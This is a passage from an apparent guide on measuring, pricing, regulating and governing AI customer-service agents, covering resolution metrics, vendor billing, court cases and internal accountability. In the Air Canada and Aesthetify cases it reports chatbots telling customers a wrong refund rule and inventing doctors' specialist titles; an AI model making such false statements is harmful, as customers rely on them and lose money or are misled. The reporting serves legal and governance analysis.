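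A stable process crosses these limits about once in 370 periods, so a manager who watches 20 daily charts should expect a false alarm every two or three weeks. The limits are also slow to detect a gradual decline, so many users of control charts add a rule about runs. Eight days in a row above the average would happen by chance in only about one in 256 sets of eight days.

The formula accounts only for chance variation. If the retailer charts all 10,000 daily conversations, the limits narrow to 4.3% and 5.7%, and the usual difference between a Monday and a Sunday may push a day's rate outside them. It is then better to compare Mondays with Mondays, or to set the limits from how much past weeks varied.

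### A changed mix of requests

A chart can also show a real change that has nothing to do with the agent's quality. Suppose refunds are 5% of requests in December and 20% in January, when people return their presents.

| | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests solved | 50% | 52% |
| Other requests solved | 90% | 91% |
| Refunds as a share of requests | 5% | 20% |
| All requests solved | 88% | 83% |

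The agent improved at both kinds of request, but its overall success rate fell by almost five points because refunds, which are harder, made up a larger share of requests in January. To remove this effect, the retailer can apply January's two success rates to December's mix of requests. The result is 89% (0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 52%), a small improvement over December.

The correction adjusts only for differences the retailer has recorded. If January's refund requests were also more complicated than December's, the table would not show it.

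### A held-back comparison group

Random assignment also accounts for differences between customers that the retailer hasn't recorded. The retailer keeps a small random group of customers on the old version, or sends them straight to staff, and compares their results with everyone else's. A staged release does this for a few days, but the held-back group should stay in place long enough for repeat contacts and complaints to arrive. The retailer should assign groups by customer, not by conversation, so that returning customers stay in the same group.

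Detecting a small effect takes many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in returns from 5% to 6%, the retailer needs about 4,300 customers in the held-back group. At 500 customers a day, filling the group takes nine days, followed by the 14-day wait for repeat contacts.

A new refund policy complicates this, because the retailer cannot leave some customers on an old agent that still promises 30 days. It could instead send the held-back group to employees who apply the new 14-day rule. If repeat contacts rise in both groups after 16 June, when the first refusals under the new rule occur, customers are probably objecting to the policy. If they rise only among the agent's customers, the fault is probably in the agent. Staff time limits the size of the held-back group, because 500 extra requests a day would occupy more than ten employees.

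### A log of changes laid over the trend

Most companies will not have a comparison group for every change, so they also need a dated list of what changed. The retailer can mark the chart with the dates of releases, model updates, new policies, price rises, website outages and advertising campaigns. A jump that begins on the day of a release is a reason to inspect that release first, but it is weak evidence that the release was the cause if three other things changed in the same week.

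The log should include changes to the measure itself. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), from the customer-service software company Zendesk, describes one that reached customers between 18 May and 1 June. Zendesk's automated resolution rate used to count only "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. It now also counts "contained" resolutions, where the agent handled a request without human involvement or follow-up, and Zendesk now separates the two types.

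Suppose 450 of a company's 1,000 conversations end in a verified resolution and 150 in a contained one. Counting contained resolutions along with verified ones raises its reported rate from 45% to 60% without any change in service. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise and recalculated up to two years of past conversations to keep the trend on its dashboard consistent. But a manager who compares June's dashboard with a figure copied into April's board report will see an increase caused by the change in counting.

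### A post-launch comparison without random assignment

A company that has already launched its agent may have no comparison group and must compare whatever data it has. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for an agent on a financial platform. The older system searched the company's help articles and wrote an answer from them. The new agent also weighs business rules and the earlier conversation, and can ask a question or hand over to a person. After launch, the team had 1,508 sessions from each system reviewed against the same criteria. The agent was right in 89.52% of sessions and the older system in 79.00%.

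Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. If both samples were random, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 13 percentage points. But customers reached the two systems through separate entry points, not by random assignment, and one entry point may have attracted simpler questions.

The whole gap could exist because the agent got easier questions. Suppose both systems were right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. The agent would score about 89% if 86% of its questions were easy, and the older system would score 79% if 60% of its questions were. There is no evidence that the mix differed this much, but the comparison cannot rule it out. Wu and colleagues call the result descriptive.

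They also ran a more controlled test, in which four configurations of the new agent handled the same 200 sessions. Better ranking of the retrieved articles raised the share of fully correct sessions from 86.5% to 88.5%, and further training of the model that makes the final choice raised it to 92.5%. Because the sessions were identical, the mix of questions cannot explain these gains. But the first gain is only four sessions, and the test did not include the older system.

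Both tests measured whether reviewers thought the agent had chosen the right response, but neither tracked whether customers contacted the company again. A company in the same position could randomly assign customers at each entry point for a month and measure repeat contacts as well as reviewed accuracy.

### Who gains from a generous definition of "resolved"

Many vendors now charge for each request their agent resolves, so the definition of "resolved" also determines the bill. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its agent, Fin. It charges when a customer confirms that the answer helped, and when a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more, which counts as an "assumed resolution". It charges for an assumed resolution even if the customer left in frustration, but not if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a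 person.

Fin's terms for use with another company's support software count a conversation as an assumed resolution when the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of the last answer. If the customer whose $80 never arrived had stayed silent for that long, the case would have been counted this way while they were still waiting for the money.

Intercom removes the charge if a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer phones instead. In the 1,000-request example, if all the returning customers phone, the retailer pays $594 for the old version and $693 for the new one, which solves ten fewer requests. If they all return to the same chat, the retailer pays about $564 for the old version and $554 for the new one.

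According to Sher, Intercom can count a conversation as resolved and charge for it if a customer asks for a person, the agent first asks for some details, and the customer stops replying. Intercom can also charge for handovers that a company writes into a procedure. The retailer would therefore pay $0.99 each time its refund procedure handed over a customer whose order details did not match, but nothing if a general escalation rule triggered the same handover.

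Other vendors define a resolution differently. Zendesk's earlier terms counted a chat as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the answer was relevant. Zendesk now charges only for verified resolutions. According to TechRadar, Zendesk's own evaluation model verifies them, so the vendor is checking its own work.

Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a price of $2 per resolution. Mansfield, who writes for the consultancy UpperEdge, says Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer gives negative feedback, asks for a person or is escalated. HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. A buyer can't tell which is cheaper without applying each company's definition of a resolution to the same conversations.

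Charging by result still has an advantage over charging by conversation, because the vendor earns nothing from an obvious failure. Salesforce also offers pricing at $2 per conversation. It reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million enquiries on its own help site. At that resolution rate, a buyer paying per conversation would spend $2.86 for each resolution.

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that such pricing aligns the vendor's interests with the client's, but it does so only as far as the chosen outcome is good for the client. Sierra's examples include a "saved cancellation", and a vendor paid for those also gains when a customer gives up trying to leave. The client should check whether these customers cancel a month later anyway. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) acknowledges that if nobody can clearly attribute an outcome to the software, the two sides end up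 in "an endless debate". Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* also expects haggling over definitions.

The client's own manager may not push back hard, because counting silence as success also helps to meet a self-service target. The finance department has a reason to object because it pays for every doubtful resolution. Zendesk's new reporting weakens this check because contained resolutions raise the reported rate but cost nothing, so nobody has a financial reason to question them.

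The retailer can keep its own definition of a solved request alongside the vendor's. For example, it could count a request as solved only if the customer did not contact it again about the same problem within 14 days, on any channel, and no employee reversed the decision. An analyst who has no self-service target to meet should calculate the figure from the retailer's own records.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

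A disputed measure of success can also affect employees' jobs. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone line. According to the Finance Sector Union's *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the bank claimed, without providing evidence, that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

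Staff described the opposite trend. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them stay, move within the bank or take redundancy.

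The bank's admission concerned the jobs, and the bank did not say that the claim about 2,000 calls was false. Neither side's statement included weekly call totals. Both accounts could be true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while other causes add more than that. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

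The claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also small. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, reports that the contact centre gets about 50,000 calls a day. If the volume was similar in 2025, the reduction was less than 1% of the total, and the extra calls from an outage or a wave of scam messages could easily hide it. To measure the bot's effect, the bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to staff and compared how many calls from each group employees had to answer. It would still have needed to forecast total calls before deciding how many people to employ.

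Even if the claim was right, it would not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. Ross said support employees handle 30 to 45 customers per shift. At that rate, about nine to 13 people could handle 2,000 calls a week. This is only a rough check, since banking calls may take longer and the 45 employees may have had other duties, but a manager could have done it in a minute before the announcement.

The bank has since replaced its older systems with a platform built with Microsoft. Tarre reports that in May 2026, customers resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions without leaving the channel. To judge how much this helped, the bank would need to know how many of those customers phoned about the same problem within two weeks.

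## The company's liability for what its agent says and does

A customer who loses money because of an agent's wrong answer may bring a legal claim. In the best-known case so far, a Canadian airline lost after arguing that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a reduced fare for people travelling after a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund.

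The airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

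Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on its website.

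Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page, but it did not explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The decision does not describe what reasonable care would have required. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no tests or reviews to assess. A company that could show how it tested an answer before release would have a better argument, though it might still lose.

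Air Canada lost on two more points because it lacked evidence. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but did not supply them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes and charges. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

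The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. (The decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

### How far the decision reaches

The tribunal decided this small claim on written evidence. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee who was not a lawyer represented the airline. The decision does not bind courts in other countries. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a legal scholar's message to a mailing list for lawyers, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development, because earlier law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed automated tools.

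Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, note that no reported South African case has tested the question, but they think the tribunal's reasoning could plausibly succeed there. The tribunal's main point is hard to dispute, since a company would also be responsible if an employee had typed the same answer.

Only a customer who relied on the statement could win such a case. Suppose a customer buys $80 headphones from the retailer on 3 June, with a 14-day refund window. On 10 June the agent finds an old article and tells the customer they have 30 days. They wait until 23 June to ask for a refund, and an employee refuses it. The customer could still have returned the headphones in time when they asked the agent, so the wrong answer cost them $80.

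A customer who first asks on 23 June, after the window has closed, is in a weaker position. If the agent promises a refund that the tool then blocks, the promise has not cost them the $80, because they had already lost the right to return the headphones. They might still have a claim under contract or consumer law, depending on the country.

### A ruling on a chatbot that a vendor built

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany (OLG Hamm) decided a case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment provider, over its customer chatbot. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick.

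In April 2025, the chatbot on Aesthetify's website told a visitor that both men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It then called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and, when asked again, specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. A consumer association sued under the German law against unfair competition, which bans misleading claims about a business's qualifications.

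In its defence, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell what had caused the answers, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. It also said that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's website texts and FAQs, none of which contained the false titles.

The association won in full. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means that Aesthetify used to talk to potential patients, and held that Aesthetify had enough control over it. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off and then changed. The changes were a new instruction to answer neutrally if asked about specialists and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The court reasoned that if the company could stop the false answers after a complaint, it had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated.

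Repairing a faulty agent is still safer than leaving it unrepaired, because each culpable repeat can bring a fine of up to €250,000 under the order. The company's ability to instruct its vendor would probably also have shown that it had control.

The case also shows that accurate articles are not enough. Aesthetify's website never called the two men specialists, so a knowledge manager checking every page would have found nothing to correct. Someone had to test the chatbot's answers to questions patients were likely to ask. The filter was a crude solution because Aesthetify had advertised that some of its other doctors were specialists, and a chatbot that cannot use the word presumably cannot tell patients about them.

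The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper said it had found no similar decision in the United States. It suggests that courts may be moving towards effectively strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it took care.

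The two cases do not fully support that reading. Moffatt won compensation because the tribunal found the airline negligent. The German association obtained an order to stop the claims and €260 in costs for its warning letter, but no compensation for patients. Still, the tribunal needed so little evidence to find negligence that a company should not rely on the need to prove it as protection.

Both cases also concern statements rather than actions such as cancelling an order, closing an account or sending money to the wrong person. A court would probably find it even easier to hold the company responsible for such actions, because they happen through the company's own systems.

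### Google's AI Overviews

Another German ruling received more attention, including international news coverage in June 2026, but is a weaker guide to customer service. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court, LG München I (2026), ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, the summary answered yes and described dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies, and one of the sources it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

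German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court did not extend this protection to Google's AI summary, because the AI had written it in its own words and structure and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users could check the summary by following the links. The court answered that a false statement does not become acceptable just because further research could disprove it, and that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check it.

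The order is an interim injunction covering most of the statements the publishers challenged. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other people's websites, so it declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication.

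The disagreement matters less for a customer agent than for a search engine:

| | Search summary | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually other people and companies | Usually the company's own products, prices and rules |
| Source | Web pages the operator does not control | Articles, procedures and tools the company controls |
| Person harmed in these cases | A business that the summary described falsely | A customer who relied on the answer, or might have |
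| Possible defence | It only passes on what others have published | That defence rarely fits, because the company is the source |

Even if higher courts adopt the Berlin view, it would not help a retailer whose agent gives the wrong refund window, because the retailer wrote the refund policy itself. The Munich ruling would be more relevant if the agent made claims about other businesses, such as by telling a customer that a rival's headphones were dangerous.

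The Munich court also considered what should happen after a complaint. Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone, but did not do so even after the publishers complained. A retailer can do this more easily because it owns the sources. A complaint about a wrong answer should therefore reach someone who can check the answer against the articles the agent retrieved.

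### Blaming an autonomous system

California removed one of these defences in 2025 when it enacted AB 316. According to DLA Piper, the law applies to civil cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law does not make a company liable for everything its agent does. The company can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others shared the fault. In the expired-card case described earlier, the retailer could not defend itself by claiming that its agent had acted independently, but it could show that the agent had issued the refund correctly and that the customer's bank had returned the money.

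The words "developed, modified, or used" cover most of the people who work on a customer agent. The vendor develops it, the retailer uses it, and either may modify it, so neither can avoid liability by blaming the agent itself. Each can still argue that the other was partly at fault, because the law allows arguments about comparative fault.

### California's 15-minute rule

Another California law regulates how customers get from the AI agent to a human. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on 28 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

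It applies to businesses with gross annual revenue above $500 million nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California. Such a business may not present its chatbot as human. If a reasonable customer would probably take the chatbot for a person, the business must make clear that it is not one, in the same medium as the conversation, which means aloud on a phone call.

During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person on every platform where the business offers customer service. An ordinary spoken or typed request must be enough. The business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment at a specific time within one business day.

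After the customer reaches a person, the business must also try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under one hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts some businesses and situations, including many communications by hospitals and delays caused by emergencies or unforeseeable failures.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, though some summaries give only the lower figure. The law has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each affected customer as a separate violation, the penalty for 100 customers could reach $995,000. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits an hour cannot sue under it.

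Earlier drafts were stricter. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that legislators considered a five-minute limit and a mandatory complaints process but removed both.

### The records that would show compliance

The law does not require businesses to keep particular records, but a company facing a prosecutor would need some. The agent's transcripts and traces cover only part of the customer's contact with the company, because much of the waiting happens in the phone system or the staff's queue.

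| Rule | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Disclosure that the agent is not human | The notice as customers saw or heard it, with the dates it was live |
| A simple way to ask for a person | Every request for a person, in any wording, and the agent's response |
| A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment | Time of the request, time an employee joined, appointment offered and time of the actual call |
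| Limits on later waiting | Start and end of every hold and transfer |
| Scope and exceptions | Account address, business hours, and times of outages or emergencies |

Requests that the agent did not recognise are the hardest to find. If a customer types "this is useless, is anyone there?" and the agent sends another article, the system may not record a request at all. The retailer could use an automated grader to look for missed requests and have staff check a sample of its verdicts. The retailer should also measure the 15 minutes from the customer's first request. An agent that spends six minutes asking for order details before starting the transfer leaves nine minutes for the queue.

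Averages are not good evidence either. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a person in a week. Employees join 900 of the conversations after an average of four minutes, and another 60 customers get an appointment for the next business day. The average wait is short, but 40 customers got neither an employee nor an appointment. Some of them may have left after three minutes, before the limit had passed, while others may have waited half an hour. The retailer needs to know how many were in each group.

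One late connection does not necessarily break the law. A company satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance. A written target, a forecast of how many customers will ask for a person, and a matching staffing plan would therefore help. If 1,000 of the retailer's customers asked for a person every day, and each employee handled 30 to 45 customers per shift, the retailer would need about 22 to 33 employees per day. A company that cut its support team without calculating this would find it harder to prove good faith.

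The law also makes it riskier to raise the self-service rate by hiding the option to reach a person. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to staff into their products. That may make compliance easier, but the large business, not its software vendor, still has the duty and faces the penalties.

The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person, who may be an employee, a contractor or another representative. The definition does not require this person to have any power to correct the AI agent's decision. A company could therefore probably meet the two-minute limit by connecting the customer to a contractor who can only repeat that the refund system declined the request.

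### Disclosure and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies a disclosure duty to most customer agents and heavier duties only to high-risk uses. Under Article 50, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty applies from 2 August 2026. It covers a retailer's refund agent, whether the agent works by chat or phone.

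The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has an AI system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name. A retailer whose vendor builds an agent with the retailer's branding may therefore be responsible for disclosure itself.

The heavier duties depend on what the agent does. An agent that explains a refund policy or reissues a bank card is normally outside the high-risk list. The list includes agents that assess a person's creditworthiness, and those that assess risk or set prices for a person's life or health insurance. It may also include an agent that infers a caller's emotions from their voice, even if the agent only handles deliveries. Nubank's credit-limit agent could also count as high-risk if it worked in the EU and assessed customers' ability to repay.

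For high-risk uses, the system must be able to log events automatically, and the company using it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias.

The Act also requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A support manager who cannot stop the agent would not meet this standard, which is close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

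Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring also applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should therefore check the amended text before relying on either date.

The Act does little to help a misled customer recover money. LG München I noted that the Act only lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to their existing legal rights. A customer who loses $80 because of a wrong answer would still need to claim under national contract, consumer or negligence law.

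### A regulator that wants a named manager

Financial regulators can go further than general AI law by holding particular people accountable. In an April 2024 update on AI, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explained how its existing rules apply to AI. These include a duty to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that requires banks and insurers to name senior managers responsible for particular areas. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

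This comes closest to specifying who must be in charge, but it leaves open whether that should be operations or engineering. At larger firms, one of the regulated roles covers both internal operations and technology. The head of a business area that uses AI also remains responsible for what happens there. A bank could therefore let its support team write the agent's procedures or leave them to engineers, as long as the responsible senior manager could show that the arrangement was reasonable.

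An ordinary retailer has even more freedom. The cases and laws described here make it responsible to its customers for what its agent says and does. They also require it to tell customers when they are talking to a machine and, if it is large and serves Californians, to offer them a person to talk to. None of these cases or laws determines who may edit the refund procedure or who must be able to switch off the refund tool.

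## Responsibility inside the company and with the vendor

The retailer is legally responsible to its customers, but it decides which of its staff must explain and correct a mistake. That decision is hard when several people contributed to the mistake, and harder when one of them works for a vendor.

### One wrong refund and four people

The earlier example was an $80 refund on 23 June for headphones bought on 3 June. The policy specialist wrote the 14-day window into the procedure on 18 May, and the agent lead approved it on 20 May. The engineer had built the refund tool with a 30-day limit, and nobody changed it. In this version of the example, the vendor also moved the agent to a newer model on 20 June. The old model had followed the procedure whenever an article contradicted it, but the new one followed the article "Returns by post", which still allowed 30 days.

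| Person | What they knew | What they probably did not know | What could have prevented the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specialist | The new window and its start date | That the tool had a limit of its own | Searching every article for the old number |
| Engineer | The tool's limit | That the policy had changed | Making the limit depend on the purchase date |
| Agent lead | The new wording, which was correct | That an article and the tool still allowed 30 days | Asking to see the tool reject a purchase outside the window |
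| Vendor | That the model would change on 20 June | That the retailer's article and procedure disagreed | Announcing the change early enough for the retailer to rerun its tests |

All four can defend their own work. The procedure had the right window, the tool worked as designed, the lead approved a correct text, and the new model may well have been better on average. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a framework from the journal *Digital Society* that calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an automated workflow.

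But the four did not have equal chances to prevent the refund. A correct limit in the tool would have blocked the payment whatever the model decided, but the engineer had no reason to change the limit without hearing about the new policy. The vendor could not have known the refund rule. The agent lead had authority over both the procedure and the tool, and could have found the mismatch by asking one question. The lead should therefore be held responsible for this refund, even though the engineer has to make the most important repair.

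### Employees who explain decisions they did not make

Suppose a friend of the first customer bought the same headphones on the same day and also asked for a refund on 23 June. This time the agent's search did not return the old article, and the agent correctly refused. The friend phones the support line, and an employee has to explain why only the first customer received $80.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 employees in the United States, five in finance, five in management and six in healthcare. Each had used an AI system regularly for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers labelled the transcripts with 102 codes, for complaints such as being unable to override the system. They then compared who made each decision, who could contest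 it and who had to explain it.

Lee and colleagues found three arrangements. In healthcare, the AI assisted clinicians, who made the final decision. In management, it set schedules or made recommendations, and staff who departed from them had to justify themselves. In finance, it approved or refused loans, and an employee, whom Lee and colleagues call the "explainer-of-record", told the customer. They call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes that the AI system partly or wholly decides. One loan officer could only apologise when only one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan.

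The finance workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what a customer might change to get a different result. They also wanted a way to correct cases the system had misjudged, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. At the retailer, the employee who takes the friend's call would need to see the purchase date, the window the agent applied and the articles it retrieved. They would also need the power to pay a refund the agent had wrongly refused.

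The finance findings come from only five people, who all worked with automated loan decisions and not in customer service. Each arrangement also occurred mainly in one sector, so the study cannot separate the arrangement's effects from those of working in a bank or a hospital. The researchers did not interview the people who decided how to use the systems, who might have said that staff had ways to escalate a case. SmarterArticles reports some wider support from a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employers also expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. The problem exists, but nobody has measured how common it is in customer service.

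### Reviewers as liability buffers

An employee who approves the agent's decisions in advance can be in a similar position. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, warn against turning human reviewers into "liability buffers" for poorly designed systems. They argue that a reviewer needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training, and authority to reject or correct the output. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". Their position paper is about small and medium-sized companies and has no field data, but a company can check the argument against its own workload.

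Suppose a manager must approve every refund above $200. The agent proposes 60 of these a day, and a proper check takes four minutes, so checking them all takes four hours. A manager with only one hour can check 15 and must either delay the other 45 or approve them unread. If a refund approved unread turns out to be wrong, the log will list the manager as the approver, although the company chose to allow only an hour for checking. Raising the threshold until only 15 refunds a day need approval would be more honest, because the company would then openly accept the risk on the rest.

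Koch and Wellbrock warn that a company tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent needs to interpret the figure. A very high rate suggests a poor agent or unclear rules. A very low rate may mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking, and the company can tell which only by separately auditing some approved cases.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples included the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The pilots on that flight were at the controls, whereas a support employee may first hear about a wrong refund days after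 the AI agent has paid it.

### Whether a named owner is only someone to blame

The usual remedy is to name one person who answers for the agent. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed. The resulting article recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and sharing responsibility among the developers, the company that uses the agent and the people who set its scope. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is far easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. The named owner may then take the blame for an AI system they did not design and had little power to stop.

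The objection is right about owners who lack authority. Suppose the retailer names as owner a support specialist who can edit procedures but cannot delay a release, get an engineer to change the refund tool or obtain traces from the vendor. That specialist would be in the moral crumple zone from the start. But having no named owner would not solve the problem, because the blame would then fall on whoever approved the last change or took the customer's call.

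A company can test whether ownership is real by reviewing past mistakes and asking what the owner could have done about each. The agent lead could have held back the new procedure until the refund tool had the same limit, so it is fair to ask why they didn't. But the lead could not have prevented a model change that the vendor never announced, so someone else has to answer for that, probably the person who negotiated the contract.

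Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, asks whether a company can name one executive who owns the whole system, not only the vendor's model inside it. An executive can reassign engineers and renegotiate contracts, but is unlikely to read many refund conversations. The retailer could make an executive responsible for staffing and contracts, and the agent lead responsible for daily results, provided it writes down which problems belong to whom. Neely also asks who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration tomorrow; when the vendor made its change on 20 June, a customer was probably the first to notice.

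### Responsibility matrices and independent review

A responsibility matrix lists who does each task, who answers for it, and whom they must consult or inform. In Koch and Wellbrock's version, the business owner answers for the process and its quality, the IT owner for connecting the systems, and the security owner for permissions. Their separate governance checklist includes managing changes to prompts and models, but the matrix has no row for this task.

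The retailer's matrix could easily have the same gap. It might list the individual tasks of the specialist, the engineer and the agent lead but have no row for making the articles, the procedure and the tool consistent, or for retesting the agent after a model change. Work that crosses departments is the easiest to leave out, so the retailer should write those rows first.

Matrices also go out of date. The consultancy Deloitte points out that they assume fixed authority, and recommends adding escalation paths and rights to override the AI. BCG (2025) warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy or new capabilities without a comprehensive review, although the effects could be dramatic. If the retailer lets its agent pay refunds of up to $500 without approval, the matrix will still list the manager who approves large refunds, but she will see far fewer of them.

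An independent reviewer may notice such gaps. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that starts from a responsibility matrix and includes interview questions for everyone involved, from leaders to the people the system affects. It defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. The reviewer might ask the specialist where else the refund window appears, and the engineer how they learn of policy changes. The answers would probably have revealed the mismatch in May.

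Kim and colleagues tried their method on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were positive, but the researchers were applying their own method, neither tool was a customer agent, and they do not claim to show that a better process causes better outcomes. A review in May would also have missed the vendor's model change in June.

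### What frontline staff should be able to stop

Support employees are often the first to hear about a fault, and the fault may continue while they look for someone with the authority to act. Koch and Wellbrock would give employees the right to see what the agent did, override its output and escalate a case. The retailer could let any trained employee correct a single decision up to a fixed sum, and let the shift lead switch off the refund tool for everyone.

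Stopping the tool costs staff time. The retailer receives about 500 refund requests a day, so an hour's stop affects roughly 21 requests and is a cheap precaution. A full day's stop would take 11 to 17 extra shifts if each shift handles 30 to 45 customers. At $250 a shift, that is about $2,800 to $4,200. By comparison, a fault that wrongly pays $80 on 2% of refund requests costs $800 a day.

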